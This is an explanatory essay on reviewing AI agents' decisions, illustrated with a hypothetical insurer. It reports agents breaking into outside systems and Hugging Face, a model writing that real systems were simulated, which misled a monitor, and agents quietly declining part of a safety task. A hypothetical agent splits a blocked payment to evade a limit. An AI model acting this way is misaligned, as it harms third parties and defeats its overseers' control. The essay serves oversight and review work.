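There is a little evidence on how often an agent should review its decisions. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compares intervals of 2, 5, 10 and 20 in a sequence of tasks and finds that five works best. Its explanation is that an agent that consolidates too often draws lessons from too little evidence, while one that waits too long misses lessons it could have used. That sounds right, but the comparison doesn't test the explanation, and five may not suit a system that handles 33 claims a day.

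### Does the timing matter?

Part of the case against self-review comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. This is consistent with Reflexion, whose agents learned from their environment whether they had failed.

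Models have improved a lot since 2023, but an untimely correction can still do harm. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this most thoroughly in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, built on the models Gemma and Qwen, on three sets of tasks. They then went back to every step except the last, tried each of four kinds of correction there, and let the agent finish each time. They asked the agent to reflect on its goal, brought in a critic, had a stronger model write the next action, or gave the agent advice from notes on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

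Correcting every run once helped Gemma on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, but lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 percentage points because many runs were already going well. The most harmful kind of correction, made at a random step, lowered the average success rate of Qwen's previously successful runs by 32 points. Qwen normally succeeds at about 65 of 100 such tasks, so this correction would lose about 21 successes and would have to fix three in five of the failures to make up for them.

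An alternative is to step in when the agent seems unsure. *ReflCtrl* (2025) finds that an internal signal associated with reflection also helps predict whether a model's answer is correct, which suggests that uncertainty already prompts models to reflect while reasoning. Li and colleagues found that a classifier using 14 measures of uncertainty, given one failed run and one successful run, could pick out the failure up to 73% of the time. But no single measure reliably showed at which step a correction would help.

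They trained their own trigger on the alternative endings to estimate how much a correction at each step was likely to help, and capped the share of successful runs it could disturb at between 5% and 30%. The trigger beat doing nothing in all 12 combinations of agent, task set and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. It beat the best of five existing uncertainty-based triggers in 11 of the 12, by an average of 2.9 points.

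When the researchers trained the same trigger to predict failure instead of the benefit of a correction, it did much worse at correcting finished runs. Gemma's success rate on AppWorld rose from 69.0% to only 69.3%, compared with 73.4% for the original trigger. The best place for a correction was often not where the agent had gone wrong, so reviewers who find an error may need to put the new check somewhere else.

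These corrections happened during a task, or after it but before anyone accepted the result, so they resemble a check before the insurer's evening payment run more than a quarterly review. The method also takes a lot of computation because someone has to rerun the agent from every step.

When an agent sees a stored lesson also matters. *Sentry* (2026) describes a shopping agent that always had its lessons in view and kept comparing products after it had found a suitable one. The same lessons worked better when the agent saw them only after the software had diagnosed a failure.

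### Rewriting a lesson too often

Consolidation can also ruin good notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without notes. They then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and update the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

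Stronger agents that managed their own notes improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% with them, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped. Zhang and colleagues blame repeated rewriting of the notes, which drops details, mixes up different kinds of task and removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. They recommend keeping the original records and not consolidating after every task.

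Careful consolidation can work better. In *Auto-Dreamer*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to consolidate an agent's notes, and rewarded it when the agent did well on later tasks. The model could also reopen the original records. On a set of simulated science tasks, the agent succeeded 41.1% of the time, 7 percentage points more than with the best rival method, and its active notes took up a twelfth of the space. Training a model this way would be much harder for the insurer, because the simulation scored every task automatically, while the insurer has only overrides, appeals and the claims its staff reread.

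### How self-review goes wrong

An agent may judge its own decisions too leniently. When Li and colleagues asked the Gemma agent how confident it was, it gave the highest possible rating at 86% of its steps, although it failed about three in ten AppWorld tasks. A failed task can contain many sound steps, so this doesn't prove that most of the ratings were wrong. But when so many steps get the top rating, the ratings give a reviewer little help in choosing which steps to check.

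One remedy is a separate grader, which another feature of Claude Managed Agents provides. The grader compares the agent's output with written criteria without seeing the agent's reasoning. Anthropic reports that the feature raised success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the grader from the agent. A grader built on the same model may also repeat the agent's mistakes, such as taking a dark photograph for a forgery.

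An agent can also store a wrong lesson. After the burst-pipe override, the insurer's system might write "Ignore dark photographs" and then start paying forged claims. *BenchTrace* (2026) includes a similar case from a text adventure, in which a reflection did not generalize beyond the situation that produced it. Someone could even plant a lesson by writing on an invoice that this firm's invoices never need checking. Codex has an optional setting that would help by not creating memories from sessions that used web searches or other outside sources.

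People can catch some wrong lessons by reviewing each one before the agent uses it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, finds that only Google's Gemini CLI puts proposed lessons in an inbox for the user to approve. Dreaming can run with or without such approval. By default it writes a new set of notes and leaves the old one unchanged, but Anthropic's programming reference also has a setting that overwrites the old notes. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) is therefore wrong, at least under the default, to call dreaming's deletions permanent. Its better criticism is that dreaming doesn't test whether the new notes help the agent find what it needs later.

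New notes can change the system's decisions as much as a model update can, so the insurer could test them the same way, by running past claims with the old notes and then the new ones and comparing the decisions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a probation period in which new memories have to pass checks before they become permanent.

If an agent still saves a bad lesson, someone has to trace where it came from. MIRIX-2.0 records a citation only if it can verify the quotation behind it, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. A developer can then return to an earlier version of the memory.

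Notes can also hold personal data that nobody meant to keep. Chronicle, an optional part of Codex, builds memories from what is on the user's screen. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the feature deletes screen captures after six hours while it is running, but the memories remain on the computer as unencrypted text files. The insurer should have its system write "Check both account numbers on the redesigned form" and leave out whose form it was, because the note could be kept longer than the claim file.

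### What to leave to a separate reviewer

An agent can reasonably review its own routine failures if software can confirm both the failure and the fix. Suppose the payment software rejects a date because the day and month are swapped. The agent can correct the date, check that the payment goes through and store the right format, so a person doesn't need to spend 20 minutes on that file. The agent can also draft the timeline for a larger review if the reviewer checks it against the original log.

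The same process fails when the agent's measure of success differs from the insurer's. If a $60,000 payment is blocked and the agent gets it out in 12 parts, the agent has succeeded by its own measure, and it might store the lesson "Split large payments". Reflecting on whether the payment arrived would not reveal the problem, so a separate reviewer has to ask whether the agent should have made the payment at all.

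Notes can't enforce the limit either. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the model treats its memory as context, and a developer who wants to block an action should use a separate control. The insurer should therefore keep the $5,000 limit in the payment software, where the agent can't rewrite it, and have the software add up each customer's payments.

Consequential events, control failures and faults that recur after a fix all need a reviewer other than the agent. So does the random sample of ordinary claims, because the agent has no signal that anything is wrong with them. The reviewer can be a person or, for a first pass, a different model, but a person should decide what to change after a serious event.

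That person should read the agent's notes as well as its decisions. Anthropic learned from its agents' shared notebook that they were quietly declining part of a safety task. At the insurer, a line such as "Split large payments" would justify a review, even if the agent had not yet acted on it.

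## How far back a review should look and when to reopen it

Suppose the reviewer who finds "Split large payments" in the agent's notes can see that the agent wrote the line on 10 May. The insurer has to decide how far back its look-back window should go and how to search the payments inside it. If the window starts on 10 May, the review will miss the earlier split payment that the agent learned from. Searching only for payments of exactly $5,000 would also miss a $60,000 payment that the agent sent in 13 uneven parts.

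### Where the window starts and ends

The window should start at the last date for which the insurer has good evidence that the fault was absent. If the agent could not send payments before 1 February, it can't have split any before then. Software can look for split payments by adding up what each account received each day, so a longer window adds almost no work and the insurer may as well search everything it still holds.

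The length matters more when a person has to read the files. Suppose the system misreads a fifth of the invoices from one brand, which appears in 50 claims a month, and nobody knows when this began. Reading 15 of a month's 50 takes five hours and has a 98% chance of finding at least one misread invoice. Working back through a year one month at a time could take 60 hours. It is quicker to start in the middle. If the sixth month shows the fault, it began in that month or earlier. Otherwise, it began later. Each check halves the months that remain, so four checks, or 20 hours, are enough. Programmers use the same method to find the change that introduced a bug. It fails if the fault comes and goes, because a clean month in the middle can lead the reviewer to search only later months when the fault began earlier.

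The window should end on the day somebody confirms that the fix works, which may be weeks after somebody notices the fault.

The review window also has to fit the question. When OpenAI let outside investigators examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the company set the window at 26 June to 13 July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. That window was sensible for finding out what the agents did to Hugging Face, but it was too short to show how the behaviour developed, because agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

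### Why the first review should be fast

The first review is usually narrow because harm may be continuing and the people affected may not know about it. METR, one of the two groups behind that investigation, has proposed a standard for such inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

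Anthropic's review of its own hacking tests in 2026 shows what a fast first review gains and what it costs.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into an outside organisation's system during a test |
| April | The earliest of three similar incidents with later models takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops its cybersecurity tests |
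| 24 July | Staff have found three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes a preliminary report |
| August | Staff find transcripts that the search had missed, and in them the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes a fuller assessment and the result of a much wider search |

Anthropic's preliminary report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), states that the two organisations the company had managed to reach had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had waited for its September assessment before telling them, they would not have known for another six weeks that an AI model had been inside their systems.

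Anthropic began looking because of someone else's incident. That is a good trigger because AI developers run similar tests on similar models, and in this case the search produced results in a day. Anthropic urged other labs to do the same. METR (2026) ran an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The home insurer could easily adopt the same rule. If another customer of its vendor announces a fault, the insurer would check its own claims for that fault within a week.

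### What the first search missed

The July search covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company used AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), acknowledges that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while compiling records for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents. By then, about seven months had passed since the January incident, long enough for many organisations to have deleted the evidence.

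A figure like 141,006, the number of runs Anthropic searched, doesn't show how many it should have searched. A second list from a source independent of the search can show whether any are missing. For example, the insurer pays about 8,400 fast-queue claims a year. If its bank statements show 8,400 payments and the decision log holds 8,250, the reviewer knows that 150 are missing from the log before reading any decisions.

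Anthropic also had a useful clue by late July, because the same partner had built the tests in all three incidents. That partner had also built the January test. Comparing a complete list of the partner's tests with the transcripts already searched would probably have exposed the gap. This is easier to see now than it was in a week when the company was also trying to contact the victims.

Wijk and colleagues tested their own coverage more directly. They drew 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and tried to trace each one to a transcript they had. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although most of the transcripts were missing small pieces. They needed this check because OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later added a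 broader set that brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators had also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

When events are as rare and serious as Anthropic's three July incidents, a review has to cover every run, because a small sample would probably miss them. Those incidents involved six of 141,006 evaluation runs. Before July, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 39%.

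### How a two-stage search loses cases

After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. It first flagged the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

Most large reviews have to work this way. Reading even the 9.2 million at one minute each would take one person about 77 working years. The method's errors are easier to see in a smaller example. Suppose the insurer wants to find every claim from the past year in which the system confused two account numbers. There are 60 such claims among 12,000, but the insurer doesn't know that. Software flags suspicious claims, and a person then reads each flagged claim for 20 minutes and recognises the fault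 in 95% of those that have it.

The *sensitivity* of the first stage is the share of faulty claims it flags. A looser first stage has higher sensitivity, but it also flags more sound claims.

| | Strict first stage | Loose first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims flagged | 90% (54 of 60) | 98% (about 59 of 60) |
| Sound claims flagged | 5% (597) | 20% (2,388) |
| Hours of reading | 217 | 816 |
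| Faulty claims found | 51 | 56 |
| Faulty claims missed | 9 | 4 |

Reading all 12,000 claims would take 4,000 hours, so even the loose version saves a lot of time. But moving from strict to loose adds about 600 hours and finds five more customers, which is well over 100 hours per customer. The insurer might accept that if each customer had lost $5,000, but it would be foolish to do so if each had only waited an extra day.

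The two stages' sensitivities multiply, so the strict version catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of faulty claims, and even a perfect reader would only raise that to 90%. Nobody opens the six faulty claims that the first stage discards, and checking the discarded claims by hand is a poor way to find them. A random sample of 300 from the 11,349 discarded claims would include at least one of the six only about 15% of the time.

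It is better to plant cases, as in the monthly test of the payment software. The insurer could invent 50 claims with the fault and count how many the first stage flags. Anthropic's four known incidents served as a small version of this test, and the search found all four. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like, and an unknown incident might look different.

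"Nothing as severe" also allows for milder cases. In October, Anthropic disclosed several, including the visa applications and the false tip to the police.

### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

The second stage of a search can fail when the reviewer accepts the AI system's own reasoning, a problem that has no parallel in a factory. Anthropic tested whether its *offline monitor*, an AI system that checks transcripts after the event, would have caught the first three incidents. (This monitor is separate from the search of 481 million transcripts.) It would probably have missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions for hours while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were a simulation. The monitor accepted this reasoning and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their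 results, it flagged about 50%.

Monitors sometimes need to see the model's reasoning. In another of the incidents, the monitor succeeded only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. It is sensible to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person review anything either run flags. This takes about twice as much computation and produces more false alarms.

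The insurer has the same problem on a small scale, because its log includes a short reason for every decision. A reviewer who reads "photograph shows signs of forgery" before opening the photograph is more likely to see a forgery. The software should hide the reason until the reviewer has chosen a queue, as it hides the outcome.

### When the explanation changes

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model that lets it act. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment was mistakenly connected, and the models seemed to take real systems for part of the exercise. By 31 August, the company also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, it called these biased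 reasoning and recklessness, and admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements in describing their beliefs.

Several experiments led to the change. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the replies that the model had received from computer systems during the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Asking the question directly may explain part of the gap, but during the run the model had described 72% of the replies as simulated, unprompted.

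In another, researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to write that they might be real, but its actions barely changed. It mostly backed off only when a line stated unambiguously that it was dealing with the public internet.

The July report had also described it as somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three models stopped when it identified its target as real. That result came from a single run, and when researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about one time in 18.

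The explanation matters because it determines the fix. If the fault was operational, Anthropic needed to seal its test environments. The later inquiry led it to conclude that it had also been wrong to leave certain alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training. The July report did promise more training in this area, so the company might have reached that conclusion anyway, but it would have had less reason to look. Even the September account is not final, because Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause, it relied heavily on AI graders, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

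Reviewers can still publish early. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that responders preserve the evidence first, before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. A preliminary report can help by separating facts from explanation. The insurer's might read: "The system sent 14 honest burst-pipe claims to the fraud investigators in May. We suspect dark photographs but have not tested this. Full findings by 15 July." Since the reason in the log is only what the system wrote, the insurer would test its suspicion by brightening the photographs and running the claims again.

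Six weeks is a reasonable first guess for the time between a first report and the full findings. Anthropic published its fuller report 41 days after its preliminary one, and OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first disclosure.

### When to reopen a closed review

A review has to close at some point or it will exhaust its staff, but the insurer must be able to reopen it to correct mistakes. When the insurer closes a review, the owner should write down which dates, systems and kinds of record it covered, how the search worked, and what would justify starting again. Four things should justify reopening a review.

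New records are the clearest reason to reopen a review. If the 150 missing payments turn up, the reviewer searches those 150 and goes back to the other 8,250 only if the new ones contain something the first search was not looking for. Anthropic did roughly this in August, when it searched the missed transcripts first and widened the search after finding an incident in them.

A fault may also return after a fix. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes an example. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board again, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the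 next day. OpenAI did not recognise what was happening until another alert on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first sighting. By then, the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board in early July. Anthropic had not looked, while OpenAI's staff looked three times but treated each sighting as a separate, finished matter. If OpenAI had been watching for unauthorised internet access after 7 July and had a rule that any instance reopened the review, it would have had about three days' warning before the attack on Hugging Face began in earnest. OpenAI has since begun to write severity-based rules for escalating such behaviour, and estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security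 team more than a day before the breach.

A better method is a weaker reason to reopen a review, because methods improve constantly. The insurer shouldn't reread three years of claims each time its vendor releases a better model. It could run the new method on a few hundred claims that the old review passed, and reopen the review if the new method finds a fault in them. OpenAI had a stronger reason because it knew what the Hugging Face behaviour looked like, and it searched millions of past training and test runs for similar misconduct.

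The last reason to reopen a review is an outside challenge that reviewers can't answer from the closed review. On 2 September, Representative Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered an earlier letter. The open questions included which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. These were the right questions, and a week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident. The letter doesn't seem to have led to its discovery, since staff had found the missed transcripts in August. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests and whose job it was to read them. Such logs would show a connection to the internet regardless of what the model wrote about it.

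Some challenges are less specific. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. A demand for details may oblige a company to publish more, but it justifies reopening a review only if it identifies a record, a period or an explanation that the reviewers did not check. Someone other than the first review's owner should decide whether it does, because the owner has the most to lose if the review is reopened.

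### What outside reviewers can settle

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators wide access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December.

These terms are more generous than OpenAI's were. Wijk and colleagues first agreed to two days on OpenAI's premises, which became six when OpenAI invited them back to work with more data. They could not run the main model involved, and their remit did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, though the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also admit they worried while drafting that a harsh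 report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report praised the investigators but argued that OpenAI was taking credit for independence it had not allowed, and called for the kind of access that US accident investigators get.

The reader has a point, although the return visits did improve the report. The amount of material was a bigger practical limit. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI to have AI agents read them. The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and probably others that they never caught. An outside reviewer who uses the same tools as the company can share its blind spots, including a tendency to trust a model's account of itself too readily.

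Access also doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate inquiry into how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to keep confidential information from other developers. In a still earlier engagement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's own report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but it could have vetoed publication. Casar has asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings on the hacking incidents in full.

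The insurer can get some of the benefit for very little money by asking a claims manager from another company to check one closed review a year. Its own staff will then have to produce every file the review was supposed to cover, and they may discover the 150 missing payments while gathering them. Anthropic found its missing transcripts before METR had examined anything, because staff had to assemble a complete set for someone else.

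## How long decision records may be kept

Anthropic's staff could find the January 2026 hacking incident in August because the company still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, as the home insurer does with its detailed logs, the staff would have had no transcripts to search. But the insurer's logs hold sensitive personal data, and European law limits how long a company may keep such data. Suppose the insurer has customers in the EU and Britain, so these limits apply to it.

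### What data-protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and Britain has kept nearly the same rules since leaving the EU. Four GDPR duties affect decision logs.

Under *purpose limitation*, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The insurer collects a photograph of a burst pipe to settle a claim. Checking whether its system handled the claim correctly is close to that purpose, and the insurer can remove most of the doubt by telling customers about such checks in its privacy notice. Using the photograph to build a fraud detector for sale to other insurers would be much harder to defend.

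Data minimisation limits what goes into the log. If the system needs only the total and the account number from an invoice, the log shouldn't hold a copy of the customer's passport.

*Storage limitation* means a company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR does not specify a number of days, so the company has to choose a period and be able to justify it. The rule does not cover anonymous data. Replacing each customer's name with a claim number does not make an insurer's log anonymous, because the insurer can use the number to look up the customer.

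The last duty is *erasure*. A customer can demand deletion if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, or the customer objects to its use and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The exceptions include data that the law requires the company to keep and data needed to bring or defend a legal claim. Internal review is not an exception, so the insurer would have to show that it still needs the record for its stated purpose. This is easier for a payment under investigation than for a claim it settled without trouble a year ago.

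Regulators offer some guidance on how long to keep records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, advises against collecting personal data merely because it might be useful, but allows an organisation to prepare for a foreseeable event that may never happen. Its example is an employer that records the blood groups of staff who do dangerous work; recording other employees' blood groups would be excessive. France's regulator, CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations keep system logs for six months to a year, or up to three years in special cases. That recommendation was meant for logs of who opened or changed personal data, and an AI system's log usually contains far more about the customer.

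### The six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act instead sets a minimum retention period. Article 12 of the text adopted in 2024 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, including events that help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs under its own control.

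Both articles make an exception where other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise, so the minimum does not allow the company to keep everything. It gives the company a legal reason to keep the required logs for six months, even if a customer asks it to erase them, but the company needs its own reason to keep them longer.

The Act specifies what each log entry must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For other systems, a company might comply by recording the time, the model version and the result. A reviewer with only those entries could see that the system sent a burst-pipe claim to the fraud investigators, but not that the photograph was too dark to read.

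The 2024 text set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a European employer that sorts job applications with AI must limit how long it keeps the logs but has no minimum period under these articles. The home insurer won't have a minimum even then, because household claims are not on the list.

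### When the records go before the discovery

If the retention window is shorter than the detection lag, the insurer can't review the event at all, or must review it without the log. Suppose lags average four months and an undiscovered event has the same chance of coming to light each month. The lags then follow an *exponential distribution*, and the share of events still undiscovered after t months is e^(−t/4).

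| Retention window | Events still undiscovered when the log is deleted | Claims in the log at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 78% | 1,000 |
| 3 months | 47% | 3,000 |
| 6 months | 22% | 6,000 |
| 12 months | 5% | 12,000 |
| 18 months | 1% | 18,000 |
| 24 months | 0.2% | 24,000 |

The insurer's 90-day window means it would lose the logs of nearly half of these events before anyone knew a review was needed. It would lose less when a fault continues. A reviewer who discovers in the seventh month that the system misreads one brand of invoice can still read the latest three months of examples, but can't find the first one or identify the earliest customers affected.

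The four-month average is an assumption. Known lags at AI developers range from a few weeks, for the misrouted Claude requests, to about 11 months, for the bioweapon filters that Anthropic had switched off on its feedback platforms. Four months is therefore plausible, but these few published cases can't establish an average.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Suppose half of the events are obvious and take one month to discover on average, while the other half are subtle and take seven. The overall average is still four months, and 21% of events are still undiscovered at six months, about the same as before. But at twelve months 9% are undiscovered instead of 5%, and at two years 1.6% instead of 0.2%. Catching the subtle faults, which are usually the reason for periodic reviews, therefore requires keeping records the longest.

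An insurer can't set the window just by measuring its own lags. If it can confirm an event only by reading a log that is kept for 90 days, it will never confirm one older than that. With a true average lag of four months, the lags it does confirm would average only 1.3 months. Someone who trusted that figure would conclude that a 90-day window catches about 90% of events, when it catches 53%. The insurer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the log, such as the dates of the events behind customers' complaints.

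Anthropic's seven-month lag was longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. A company that deleted transcripts after exactly six months would have deleted this one, from January, by 31 July, before staff came across it in August. The Act would probably not have required Anthropic to keep it anyway, because the logging duties cover high-risk systems and the Act largely exempts testing before release. On the exponential curve, 17% of events take more than seven months to discover, so the lag was not extraordinarily long.

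### Arguments over keeping more

The best argument for keeping records longer is that it protects the people in them. Many of the workers whom Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused of fraud learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed. A short retention period would have left people in their position unable to find out what the system had done. Deleting logs quickly protects customers' privacy, but it also shields the company from their complaints.

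The legal objection is that "the log might be useful" is not a specified purpose, because the same reason would justify keeping every record forever. The insurer needs a statement more like this: "We keep the system's log for twelve months so that we can find and correct faults that sent claims to the wrong queue. We expect to discover about one such fault in five more than six months after it starts." A regulator could check that claim against the insurer's past faults.

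According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the US cybersecurity agency likewise wants every retention decision to trace back to a specific question the organisation would need to answer during an incident. An insurer that can't say what question an old photograph would answer has no good reason to keep it. The agency also warns that a log can be useless if it arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps.

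Stored records can also leak, and deleting them sooner limits what a leak can expose. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats.

Companies also find new uses for data they already hold. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely and undermined parents' requests to delete them. The government said Amazon had used the recordings to improve its algorithms. A log kept as safety evidence can become training data in the same way, and purpose limitation exists largely to prevent such reuse.

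The insurer can estimate what it gains by keeping records longer. Suppose, using invented figures, that its system makes 20 hidden errors a year that somebody eventually discovers, and that there is a 2% chance each year of a breach that exposes the whole log. Extending the window from six months to twelve preserves the evidence for three or four more errors a year, but exposes the records of another 120 claims a year on average. Extending it from twelve months to eighteen exposes 120 more again, but preserves the evidence for less than one extra error a year. The first extension is easy to defend if the errors are $90,000 payments to strangers, but hard if each one delays a customer by a day. The second extension is probably never worth it for the full log.

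### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep, until further notice, ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete their chats. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

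The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the main paid subscriptions and most business customers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu versions, as well as customers with zero-retention contracts, whose data OpenAI did not store. A district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

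ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users, and for more than four months OpenAI kept chats that users believed were gone, in case a tiny fraction of them showed copyright infringement. The publishers had a real concern, since OpenAI couldn't restore a chat after deleting it. But keeping a random sample of deleted chats would have been enough to show how often people used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles, and would have left most users' deletions alone.

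The parties turned to a sample for the next stage. The publishers had sought 120 million chats, and OpenAI had offered 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample, saying that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search it for relevant chats first. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

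If OpenAI's percentage was right, fewer than 2,000 of the chats were relevant. The publishers still had a fair reason to want the rest, because keyword searches miss cases and calculating how common something is requires knowing how many chats lack it. Removing names only partly protects users, since people type their own names, employers and illnesses into chats.

These 20 million chats all predated the preservation order. OpenAI had them because it stored them in the ordinary course of business. The insurer should assume that anything in its decision log could end up with the other side's lawyers, even if it keeps the log only for safety reviews.

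### Holds that start with a trigger

A company can set a short default retention period and, when a trigger fires, place a *hold* on certain records, which is an instruction to stop deleting them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends this arrangement, in which AI developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation requires more time.

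A narrow hold affects few people. Suppose the insurer keeps its full log for six months and a handler reports that the system misread one brand of invoice, which appears in 50 claims a month. A hold on those claims would cover about 300 records, while a hold on the whole log would cover 6,000. But the reviewer may not know at first whether the fault lies in the invoice, the model version or the handler's screen. The insurer could hold everything for two weeks, then release whatever the first sample of files shows to be irrelevant.

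The threshold for pausing the deletion of records can be lower than the threshold for a review. Five stopped payments in a month are weak grounds for a full review, but it takes a minute to stop the deletion of payment logs for 60 days, and the earlier evidence will still be there if a sixth and seventh case follow.

A hold can't recover records the company has already deleted. If Anthropic had kept test transcripts for exactly six months and placed a hold on all of them on 23 July, when its review began, the hold would have saved only transcripts dated after 23 January. Holds therefore help most with faults that people notice quickly. For the 22% of events still undiscovered after six months, the only remedy is a longer default retention period.

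The hold also has to apply to everyone who has a copy. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and hears about the fault in the sixth week, the insurer may have the system's answer but no record of how the vendor's software produced it. The contract should require the vendor to start a hold within a day of being told.

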